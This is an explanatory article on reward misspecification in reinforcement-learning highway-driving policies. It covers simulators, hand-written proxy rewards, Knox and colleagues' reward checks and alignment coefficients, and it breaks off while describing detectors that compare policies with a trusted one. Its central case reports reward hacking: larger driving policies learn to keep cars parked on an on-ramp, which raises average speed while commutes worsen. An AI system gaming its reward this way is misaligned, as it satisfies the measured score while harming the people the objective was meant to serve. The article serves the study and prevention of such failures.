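# Human feedback and proxy reward failures in highway driving policies trained by reinforcement learning

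## Background: how a highway driving policy is trained

Reinforcement learning produces software by trial and error. Roughly speaking, a program drives a simulated car, a scoring function gives each moment of the drive a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise the total. After enough rounds, the result is a *policy*, a learned rule that maps what the car observes to an action. People still have to write the scoring function, and what they want from a driver is hard to fit into one number: no crashes, but also reasonable progress, a comfortable ride and some consideration for everyone else on the road. A policy that maximizes a badly written score can drive very oddly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let people correct the policy, often while keeping the written score. Most of that work takes place in simulators.

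### One car, one decision per second

A common choice is highway-env, an open-source simulator of multi-lane roads that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses it to simulate a straight road with five lanes and 40 vehicles. The policy drives one of those vehicles and makes one decision per second. A drive ends after 50 decisions, or earlier if the car crashes.

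Before each decision, the policy receives the *state*, which here is a table of 35 numbers. (Strictly speaking, this is an observation because it leaves out most of the traffic, but "state" is the usual word.) The table has a row for each of five vehicles and seven columns: a flag for whether the vehicle exists, its position along and across the road, its speed in those two directions, and the cosine and sine of its heading. In a worked example from the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, part of the simulator's manual, another car's position and speed are given as 0.08, 0.04, −0.075 and 0. These scaled values mean that the car is 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to the side and 1.5 metres per second slower.

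The top row always describes the policy's own car, so the five rows leave room for only four neighbours. The Farama Foundation's source code fills the table this way, although Jiang and colleagues write as if the input covered the five nearest neighbours as well. By default, the code also leaves out vehicles behind the car, and the published configuration lists no change to that setting. If the default held, the policy changed lanes with no information about the vehicles behind it.

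The policy outputs one of five *actions*: left, right, faster, slower or idle. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, the actions change a target lane or target speed, and built-in controllers steer and adjust the throttle to reach it. An impossible action, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, counts as idle.

Then comes the *reward*, the number that scores the step. The usual form in the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* has a term for speed and a term for crashing:

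$$r = w_{\text{speed}}\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - w_{\text{crash}}\cdot\text{crash}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, "crash" is 1 if the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter picks the two weights.

A policy that grabbed the largest reward available each second would drive badly, because a lane change often pays off only later. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the drive (step $T$), with later rewards counting for a little less:

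$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Jiang and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. The reward from the last of 50 steps then keeps 61% of its value, so training can reinforce an overtaking manoeuvre that takes several seconds.

In a made-up example, the speed weight is 1 and speeds run from 19 to 30 metres per second (about 68 to 108 km/h), the range in Jiang and colleagues' configuration. The car is following another at 22 metres per second, which gives it a reward of 3/11, or about 0.27, every second. Staying there for the whole drive gives a return of 10.8. Suppose moving left now would let the car reach 30 metres per second after five seconds, without a crash. It would then receive a reward of 1 every second, and its return would be 35.9.

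The *Q-value* of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the policy's estimate of the return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as usual. A policy that has learned to overtake will do so one second later if it idles now, so in the example the Q-value of "left" is 35.9 and the Q-value of "idle" is 35.2, nowhere near 10.8. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Because the values are so close, a small error in the estimates can change what the car does.

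A neural network produces the estimates, and they start out as noise. Training improves them by making each one agree with what happened a second later. The car takes action $a_t$, collects reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state, and the algorithm then shrinks the squared error

$$\Big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s_{t+1},a')\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the same network. In words: the value of moving left now should equal the reward for this second plus the discounted value of the best action in the next one. News of a crash travels backwards this way, one step per update, until the network gives low values to the decisions that led up to it. (Jiang and colleagues add a version of this error that looks 20 steps ahead, which speeds things up.) The car also has to try actions that currently look inferior, or it would never find out that they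 are better, so in their method it takes a random action 1% of the time. Their highway runs lasted 150,000 steps, about 42 hours of simulated driving.

Highway-env leaves nearly all of these settings to the user. The defaults in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* are four lanes, 50 vehicles and 40-second episodes, with a small bonus for keeping right. Two papers that both used "highway-env" may therefore have measured crash rates under rather different conditions.

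### Flow and MetaDrive

In highway-env, the reward usually concerns one car. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) introduces a simulator of the same name, built on the traffic simulator SUMO, for studying how automated cars affect the traffic around them. One policy may drive several vehicles at once among simulated human drivers, and the reward is typically a statistic of the whole road. In the paper's main experiment, 22 cars circle a single-lane track. When simulated humans drive all of them, stop-and-go waves form spontaneously, as they do with real drivers. Wu and colleagues put a learned policy in one of the cars. It received three numbers (its own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed), and its reward combined the average speed of all vehicles with a penalty on acceleration. That one car eliminated the waves. Across all their road layouts, automating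 5 to 10% of the vehicles raised average speed by at least 40% over human driving.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, applied Flow to two highway layouts, one where cars merge from an on-ramp and one where four lanes narrow to one. The policy receives the position and speed of each automated car and of its neighbours in front and behind, and sets the automated car's acceleration. People in the automated cars count for only a small part of an average in such a set-up, which is relevant when a policy treats them badly.

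Wu and colleagues train the Flow policies with policy-gradient methods, which Pan and colleagues also use. These methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions to increase the expected return. They do not need to pick the action with the highest Q-value, so they suit controls like acceleration that can take any value in a range.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *MetaDrive* that highway-env and similar simulators reduce driving to a handful of high-level choices. Highway-env also offers direct control of throttle and steering, but many experiments don't use it. MetaDrive models the chassis and wheels with a physics engine. According to MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering angle, and the other presses the accelerator when positive and the brake when negative. The policy's main input is 240 distance readings in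 a circle around the car, out to 50 metres. The roads are assembled from blocks that include ramps, roundabouts and intersections, so a result from MetaDrive is more about driving in general than about highways.

MetaDrive is relevant here mainly because a person can take control of a car. Users assign each car a controller, which can be a human, and can change the assignment during a drive. Highway-env also has a manual mode, operated with the arrow keys, but the policy's actions have no effect while it is on.

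Odd as it may seem, the three simulators share their human drivers. By default, or in their standard experiments, all of them fill the road with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for acceleration:

$$\dot{v} = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{H}{h}\right)^{2}\right]$$

A car speeds up until it reaches its preferred speed $v_0$, unless the gap $h$ to the car in front gets close to the driver's desired gap $H$. The desired gap grows with speed. With Wu and colleagues' settings, it is 22 metres when both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The formula reproduces traffic jams well, but it leaves out drivers' moods and phone use, so a policy that drives well among cars following the formula has only been shown to work with such cars.

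### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Suppose a city wants its residents to spend less time in traffic. Measuring speeds on every street costs too much, so the city measures only the highways and tells its traffic engineers to raise highway speeds. Those speeds rise every month, partly because the engineers push congestion onto local streets, but the average trip takes longer.

The example, adapted from Pan and colleagues, illustrates three terms that the rest of the subject depends on. Highway speed is the *proxy reward*, the numerical score that training maximizes, which only approximates what people want. Residents' total time in traffic stands in for the *true reward*, the score that would fully express what people want. Over the months, optimization raised the proxy reward while the true reward fell, which is called *reward hacking*. Pan and colleagues produced a highway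 version in Flow, where a policy scored on average speed learned to block an on-ramp.

No one can write down the true reward for driving, or they would train on it. Experimenters instead choose a score to treat as the true reward, train a policy on a deliberately flawed variant, and track both. Pan and colleagues, for example, chose a mix of commute time and acceleration. This is a fair way to study how reward hacking happens, but it cannot show that the chosen score is what any actual driver wants. One reason is that drivers differ. *HMIway-env*, by Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, extends highway-env with a caution setting that makes surrounding cars appear larger, and therefore closer, to the simulated driver. A ride that suits someone at one end of that setting would presumably annoy or frighten someone at the other.

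Simulator developers acknowledge that their rewards are proxies. The Farama Foundation calls choosing a reward that yields realistic driving a challenging problem and does not try to solve it. It prefers a simple reward and hopes that sensible habits will emerge. For example, a car should learn to keep its distance without being rewarded for it, because the car in front might brake. Li and colleagues also leave more careful reward design for MetaDrive to future work.

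A policy may drive badly because its proxy reward is wrong, or because the algorithm never found a good policy. The algorithm can fail this way when training is too short or rewards are too rare to learn from. The resulting policy scores poorly even on its proxy reward, and the sensible response is better training. A policy that has learned the wrong goal well earns a high proxy reward but still drives in unwanted ways. More training on the same reward will not help and may make its driving worse. Jiang and colleagues also draw this distinction, and their method is meant to address both problems.

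In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since one has to know what a high score would look like. One of Jiang and colleagues' own rewards is a case where this is easy to work out. It gives −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. Their written instructions to human labelers, meanwhile, were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. A car that dawdles behind a truck for 50 seconds gets 0, the highest return there is. Its policy has learned everything that this reward can teach, and overtaking was never part of it. (This isn't reward hacking in the sense above, because nothing needs to get worse during training. The score just leaves out most of what people wanted.)

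### Four kinds of feedback

A *labeler* is the person or, quite often, the program that supplies the missing information. Jiang and colleagues used *simulated labelers* for most of their experiments. These were policies they had trained earlier on a reward of their own design. They used human labelers only in a smaller study with 500 labels. A simulated labeler can supply many labels at little cost, but its preferences come from another hand-written score. Good results with simulated labelers are therefore evidence that a method can pass on a preference, but weaker evidence that it works with the preferences people have.

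Labelers mostly judge recordings. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions in one drive, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it, ten seconds in Jiang and colleagues' highway experiments. Four kinds of feedback have been important for driving policies, and they make quite different demands on a person's time and attention. With a corrective action, the labeler picks a state in a recorded segment and names the action the car should have taken there. In a takeover, a person watches the car drive and takes control when it is about to do something wrong. For marked segments, the labeler goes through a recording and flags the stretches where the driving was good or bad, without having to say what the car should have done instead. In a pairwise comparison, the labeler says which of two trajectories is better.

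## Write the proxy reward and test it before training

All four kinds of feedback supplement a reward that someone has already written. That reward can have many errors, and a designer can find many of them with simple arithmetic before training.

### Five rewards for the same road

A common way to write a driving reward is to list some events, give each one a weight, and add up the weights of whatever happened in the last second. Jiang and colleagues wrote five rewards for their highway this way, using four events:

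| Reward | Lane change | High speed | Low speed | Crash | Rescaled to [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRExp | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 | yes |
| PR1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| PR2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| PR3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| PR4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |

Jiang and colleagues trained their main simulated labeler on PRExp, so that reward stands in for what people want in most of their highway experiments. They also wrote a second set of five for a simulated labeler that favours the right-hand lanes, so the paper contains two definitions of good driving on the same road. PR4 is the crash-only reward from their study with human labelers.

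Their configuration defines high speed as 21 metres per second or more and low speed as anything less. Taken literally, this is a threshold, so a car earns no extra reward by going from 22 to 30 metres per second. Highway-env's usual speed term is a sliding scale, but the calculations below assume the threshold. A sliding scale would give much the same figures for the slowest and fastest driving, with intermediate rewards for speeds in between.

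### What the rescaling does

For every reward except PR4, Jiang and colleagues squeeze each second's total $r$ into the range from −1 to 1. The lowest total $m$ is the sum of the negative weights, the highest total $M$ is the sum of the positive ones, and the rescaled reward is

$$r' = 2\,\frac{r-m}{M-m} - 1$$

For PR1, $m$ is −2 and $M$ is 2, so the formula halves the total. A second at high speed scores 1, and a second at low speed scores −0.5. A crash at high speed has a raw total of 2 − 1 = 1, which becomes 0.5, so the policy still receives a positive reward in the second it crashes.

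Jiang and colleagues don't print these scores, but they follow from the weights and the rule. The same arithmetic for all five rewards gives:

| What happens in one second | PRExp | PR1 | PR2 | PR3 | PR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| High speed and a lane change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low speed | −0.13 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash at high speed | 0.03 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
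| Crash at low speed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under PR1, the main deterrent to crashing is that the drive ends, and the crash penalty itself is only half a point. A car that crashes after ten seconds loses another 40 seconds at 1 point each. With the discount factor of 0.99, those points are worth 32.8 at the moment of the crash.

This deterrent depends on the rest of the drive earning positive reward. If the car is stuck in slow traffic for the whole 50 seconds, PR1 gives it −0.5 every second, for a return of −19.7. An immediate crash would return −1, so PR1 ranks it far above the slow, safe drive. PRExp does too, by a smaller margin (−1 against −5.1). Training won't necessarily produce deliberate crashes, because a real policy can usually escape slow traffic by changing lanes, but the reward doesn't discourage them in a traffic jam.

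PR3 and PR4 have identical weights and differ only in the rescaling, which turns PR4's 0 for an uneventful second into +1, so PR3 rewards staying on the road. The added constant matters because a crash cuts the drive short; it would change nothing if all drives lasted equally long. Under PR3, crashing in the first second lowers the return by 40.5 points and crashing in the last second lowers it by 1.2. Under PR4, the figures are 1 and 0.6. PR3 also provides a signal every second, whereas PR4 gives none until something goes wrong.

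### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a hand-written reward and applies them to 19 published papers. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail and had to ask the authors for the full set-up of nine. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the other four is only a warning.

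The first check is for *reward shaping*, extra terms that steer the policy towards a way of driving instead of measuring how the drive turned out. Knox and colleagues found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers. For example, two highway rewards in their appendix deduct 0.01 and 0.25 points for a lane change, while Jiang and colleagues' PRExp and PR2 add 0.2. Presumably nobody cares about lane changes as such, but the penalty discourages moving away from an erratic driver, and the bonus rewards weaving. Some shaping methods guarantee that the extra terms don't change which policies are best. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed such a guarantee.

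The second check compares the returns of two drives that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one where the car stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

One of the seven reward functions, for highway driving, gives up to 1 point per time step for speed, half a point for overtaking and −10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second because the driving paper's first author did not know the figure. On that assumption, a car at top speed gains 10 points in a third of a second, enough to offset a collision. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores about 670 points, compared with 0 for not making the trip.

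Jiang and colleagues' rewards can go through the same check. Their cars never drive below 19 metres per second, so a slow, safe drive has to replace the parked car. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which makes the returns plain sums:

| Reward | Fast, crash in second 25 | Slow and safe for 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PRExp | 21.6 | −6.4 |
| PR1 | 24.5 | −25 |
| PR2 | 19 | 0 |
| PR3 | 23 | 50 |
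| PR4 | −1 | 0 |

The three rewards that give credit for speed fail the test, including the one used to represent human preferences. PR3 and PR4 pass, but they give a fast, safe drive the same score as a slow one.

(The third check, on risk, is explained below.) The fourth check looks for loopholes and, unlike the others, needs a trained policy. When a policy shows a bad habit, the designer takes a recorded trajectory, edits out the habit while changing as little else as possible, and compares the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward is encouraging the habit. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, but they suspect that the designers had already patched them before publishing.

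The fifth check is for anything the reward leaves out. Jiang and colleagues' rewards have no term for comfort, following distance or the effect on other drivers. The sixth is for double counting, such as a collision penalty alongside a repair-cost penalty. PR1 has a mild case of this because every second is either fast or slow, so its bonus and its penalty both measure speed.

The seventh check is how the designer chose the weights. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, repeatedly training a policy, watching it and adjusting the weights. Weights tuned this way may suit one algorithm and length of training but work poorly with others. They also bias comparisons between algorithms towards the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues allow adjustments when watching the policy has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

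The eighth and final check is whether a paper reports the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive. Of the ten papers, only the one by Jiang and colleagues reports all four thoroughly, apart from the doubt about the speed threshold.

### Kilometres per collision

Most people would rather leave a car parked than have it crash for certain, but they do accept some risk every time they drive. The third check works out how much crash risk a reward allows before parking has the higher expected return. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

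$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $G$ is the return of that kind of trip. Knox and colleagues apply this to a reward for crossing an intersection, one of the two that had passed the second check. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. They assume that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a parked car runs out the 20-second time limit. The returns are then:

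- success: 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, which makes 0.8
- parked: 100 steps at −0.01, which makes −1
- crash halfway: 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, which makes −10.1

Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing that ended in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 20 metres, or 0.11 kilometres per collision. A policy that crashed every 120 metres would therefore still earn more reward than a car that stayed put.

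The other reward that had passed, from a system for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, comes out at 1.02 kilometres, which makes it the strictest of the nine. The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which doesn't lead to that result, but recomputing the penalty from the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which does.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues plot estimates for American drivers, based on police-reported collisions compiled by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They estimate that a car that crashes every 1.02 kilometres has 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and they assume that drinking multiplies a teenager's crash rate by 37. These figures imply a collision roughly every 2,000 kilometres for the drunk teenager and every 75,000 for the sober one. They are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, since the first version of the paper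 had 4,666 in place of 2,000, which would give about 176,000 kilometres for the sober teenager. Police reports also miss many small bumps that a simulator would count, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the simulated cars and human drivers, though surely not by a factor of thousands.

Jiang and colleagues' main simulated labeler covers about 1.2 kilometres per drive, so matching even the drunk teenager's crash rate would mean crashing once in about 1,700 drives. Each of their evaluations has 50 drives, which is too few to show whether a policy crashes that rarely.

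Raising the crash penalty can make the reward for speed too small to learn from easily. Suppose a reward pays 1 point per second for fast driving and nothing for slow driving, and the designer wants the break-even point at 75,000 kilometres. At 30 metres per second, that distance takes 2.5 million seconds, so the penalty has to be about 2.5 million points. After rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, the difference between fast and slow driving would be less than a millionth of a point per second. A network with even slightly noisy return estimates would have trouble detecting it.

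Knox and colleagues discuss a second problem. A beginner policy crashes constantly, so a heavy crash penalty correctly teaches it not to drive, and it never improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving gets better. Both ideas seem sensible, but Knox and colleagues leave the demonstration to future work.

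The penalty also has to be weighed against everything else people want, which requires a common unit. Knox and colleagues propose money, and note that the US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other parts of driving are harder to value in money. For instance, a reward for progress along the route gives the same expected score to a taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second.

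### Comparing a reward with a person's judgments

The second check works only for pairs of drives with an obvious winner. For the rest, a designer can ask a person. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and others introduced in 2025, summarizes how well a reward agrees with the answers. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the designer computes the return of each trajectory under the reward, and the coefficient is

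$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs where the reward and the person agree on the better trajectory, and $Q$ is the number where they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement, and computing it requires no training.

In an invented example, a person judges ten pairs of highway drives. In six pairs both drives are safe, and the person picks the faster one. The other four compare a fast drive that has a crash halfway with a slow, safe one, and the person picks the safe one. PR1 agrees with the person on the first six and disagrees on the other four, so it scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. PR4 agrees on the four crash pairs and ties on the rest, so it scores 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63. With nine safe pairs and one crash pair, PR1 would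 rise to 0.8 and PR4 would drop to 0.32, even though the rewards and the person's preferences are the same. The coefficient also counts a disagreement about a crash the same as one about a few kilometres per hour, so the crash checks are still needed when the score is high.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people write rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners each tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They tried to match the preferences of a "domain expert", one of the paper's authors, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five saw the return their weights gave each trajectory, and the other six also saw the coefficient.

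Policies trained on the second group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the first group, and the second group reported a lower workload. Muslimani and colleagues call the difference in landings statistically significant, but the groups are tiny. The first group's average and standard error are exactly what you would get if one participant's reward worked every time and the other four never did. Participants still changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient on screen, compared with 50 times without it.

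Muslimani and colleagues therefore automated the tuning. Counting agreements gives a training algorithm nothing to follow, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every count as it was. Their *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth curve, and training adjusts the reward's weights to maximize the average of

$$y\,\tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

over all pairs. Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns, $y$ is 1 if the labeler preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. The curve flattens at both ends, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has almost no influence. The usual method, cross-entropy, lets such pairs pull hard on the weights. Ignoring them helps when the label was a mistake. When the label was right and the reward is badly wrong, it could presumably hurt.

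Muslimani and colleagues ran their driving experiments in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. To label drives for speed, they compared lap times from 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and marked the shorter time as better, without using human judgments. This produced 1,429 comparisons. Fitting the reward to them could change only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised that weight from the default of 1 to 7, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5. Policies averaged 270.7 seconds per lap when trained with the Soft-TAC reward, 277.7 with the cross-entropy reward and 276.0 with the default reward.

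For races against 19 opponents, they ranked drives as more aggressive or more timid, using indicators such as collisions and time off the track. The timid Soft-TAC reward had a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with a default of 0.5, and its policies collided less and finished further back. The aggressive reward matched its labels, which favoured collisions, and had almost no collision penalty. Its policies hit other cars more often than policies trained on the default reward but did not finish significantly higher.

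Results with human labels were less clear. With the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons, Soft-TAC policies landed on the pad 70% of the time and cross-entropy policies 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Policies trained on the game's hand-written reward landed there 100% of the time. In two simulated robot tasks, with ratings from six or seven people, Soft-TAC was slightly ahead in one and somewhat further ahead in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

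### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also draft the reward. In Eureka, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, the model writes rewards as program code. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their user study because most must train a policy before giving any feedback, which would keep participants waiting too long.

For driving, this is a faster version of the trial and error that worried Knox and colleagues. If only crash rate and average speed determine which draft is best, no person has judged the reward. The drafts are ordinary formulas, though, so a designer can calculate the reward each one gives for a drive that crashes halfway through, and discard the worst before spending any computing time on them.

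## Find out how the trained policy exploits its reward

Calculations like these cover only the drives that the designer thought to compare. During training the car tries far more, and it sometimes settles on a way of driving that nobody had considered. Later papers often discuss one such case, the blocked on-ramp that Pan and colleagues documented in 2022.

### The blocked on-ramp

Simulated human drivers fill a straight highway, and the policy controls automated cars waiting to merge from the ramp. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a version where the policy receives 50 numbers, outputs ten accelerations at once and drives for 300 steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms of the proxy and true rewards. Both include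 a term for acceleration and a small one for headway, the distance between vehicles. They differ only in the main term, where the proxy reward uses the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward uses commute time.

Pan and colleagues trained neural network policies of different sizes on the proxy reward. The small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. The large networks learned to stay stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the highway cars no longer had to make room and greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp. But the average commute got much longer, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

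Both can happen at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars are driving along an 840-metre stretch of highway, one car is on the ramp, and the simulation stops after 300 seconds.

| | The ramp car merges | The ramp car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 28 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Average speed** | **27.6 m/s** | **28.6 m/s** |
| Commute of each highway car | 30 s | 28 s |
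| Commute of the ramp car | 42 s | at least 300 s |
| **Average commute** | **30.6 s** | **at least 41.0 s** |

If $N$ highway cars each lose $\Delta v$ when the ramp car merges at speed $v_{\text{ramp}}$, then keeping it on the ramp raises the average speed whenever

$$N\,\Delta v > v_{\text{ramp}}$$

Here that is true as soon as the highway has more than ten cars. The result is very different for commute time. Staying put saves the highway drivers a total of 40 seconds but adds 258 seconds to the ramp car's commute. The highway would need 130 cars to justify that, and more if the simulation ran for longer. This is because a car can't go slower than zero, which limits how much one stopped car can lower the average speed, while its commute time keeps growing as long as it waits.

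As long as every car keeps moving, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for commute time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) let a model of human driving control the automated cars and found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues looked at drives by their own policies and found a negative correlation between the proxy and true rewards in this task, the only one among the environments they tested. The two findings are compatible because they describe different driving. They also show a limit of checking a reward against a person's judgments, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. If all the recordings show ordinary traffic, the speed reward could agree with the person almost every time, and the check could miss the failure that appears in the trained policy's driving.

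You can't detect this failure from the average speed of all cars, but you can from the longest wait on the ramp, the number of cars that complete a merge, or the average speed of the ramp cars alone.

Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes can show whether the reward or the training is at fault. In the invented example, the parked car scores 28.6 and the merging car 27.6, so better training on the same reward would not bring the merge back. If the merging car had scored higher, the training would have been at fault, because the policy would have missed the higher-scoring behaviour.

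As a second kind of test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the true reward in the same task. They report the median true reward of five training runs, in thousands, where closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the speed reward scored −57.4, the model of human driving scored −2.3, and policies trained on the true reward scored −0.9. Reinforcement learning could therefore find a good policy in this task, but with the speed reward it found one that scored 25 times worse than the human model. A designer who doesn't have the true reward can run a version of this test with another plausible score, such as the longest commute.

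Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the same failure and report that the parked cars also keep other vehicles from getting onto the highway. All these papers reuse the task from Pan and colleagues, so they confirm that the result is reproducible but are not evidence about other road layouts or real drivers.

### Better optimizers, worse driving

The small networks drove better than the large ones because they were worse at maximizing the speed reward, which was wrong from the start. Their poor learning hid the problem, so anyone who tests a reward on a small network before training the full-sized one could miss this kind of flaw.

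Pan and colleagues looked for the same pattern with nine proxy rewards, four for traffic and the others for a pandemic simulator, a blood glucose simulator and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they made the policy's networks wider and deeper, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew.

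Three of those five are traffic rewards. One is the speed reward from the on-ramp, another measures speed only near the merge, and the third has too small a penalty for lane changes. The remaining traffic reward has too small a penalty for acceleration, but larger networks did not do worse with it. A reward can evidently be wrong without the error mattering much, though it's hard to know before training which errors are harmless.

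Besides changing network size, Pan and colleagues varied the policy's capability in traffic by changing how precisely it could control the car. They rounded its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step size. With finer steps and the same network, the proxy reward stayed about level while the true reward fell. This isn't reward hacking as defined earlier, because the proxy reward didn't rise. It's arguably harder to notice, since the only score the designer can see barely changes while the driving gets worse.

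"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also tested training time and the quality of observations in other environments. In Riverraid, the true reward was for surviving and flying smoothly, but the proxy reward gave smoothness too little weight. Longer training raised both rewards at first, but then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, more testing of the population gave the policy more accurate information about infections. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and its true reward fell slightly. Longer training and better sensors would probably also make the blocked on-ramp more common, but neither experiment involved traffic.

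The closest evidence on the effect of training time in traffic comes from a repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons from simulated labelers to repair the speed reward, then trained policies on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair. The true reward stayed the same or improved in traffic but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator, so a repaired reward can still contain errors that appear only with longer training.

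### Sudden changes

For four of the five harmful rewards, including all three in traffic, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size. At the same point, the proxy reward jumped and the policy started to behave in a visibly different way. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, after abrupt physical changes such as water freezing. They worry that a developer who trains larger and larger policies, and sees acceptable results each time, has no good grounds for expecting the next one to be acceptable too.

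The on-ramp suggests one reason why the change might be abrupt. In the invented example, suppose the car creeps onto the highway at 10 metres per second and slows the other cars to 26. The average speed is then 25.2, which is lower than for a normal merge and lower than for a parked car. So a policy that already merges well loses reward if it merges a bit more slowly, and it only gains by stopping altogether. If the real task has a similar dip between the two strategies, a training run will either get across it or not, with little in between. (This wouldn't explain why larger networks get across more often. Perhaps they are simply better at telling apart the situations where stopping pays.)

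One well-behaved policy is weak evidence that its reward is well designed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training is never guaranteed to find the best policy for a given reward, so a policy may merge politely only because training missed a behavior that would earn more reward. As a fairly easy precaution, a designer can train a larger network than the one intended for use and watch recordings of what it does, especially to the cars that contribute least to the average.

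### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Watching recordings takes time, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a program could classify policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. They assumed that the developer already has a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable though not outstanding. Their benchmark for such programs is called Polynomaly.

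Their detectors compare the actions of the two policies. In traffic, the unknown policy drives five times, for 270 steps each. At every tenth step, the detector also shows the current state to the trusted policy and asks how likely it would be to choose each possible acceleration. That gives two probability distributions over the same set of actions, $p$ for the unknown policy and $q$ for the trusted one. One measure of the difference between them is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

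$$\frac{1}{2}\int \left(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2 da$$

The distance is 0 if the two policies would act identically and 1 if they have no action in common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a similar measure. The detector then takes the average or range of the distances from all the drives and flags a high result as suspicious.

One author labeled the test policies by comparing their true reward scores and left out ambiguous policies. "Problematic" means low-scoring compared with other policies in the same task, and the label doesn't depend on anyone watching the car drive. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

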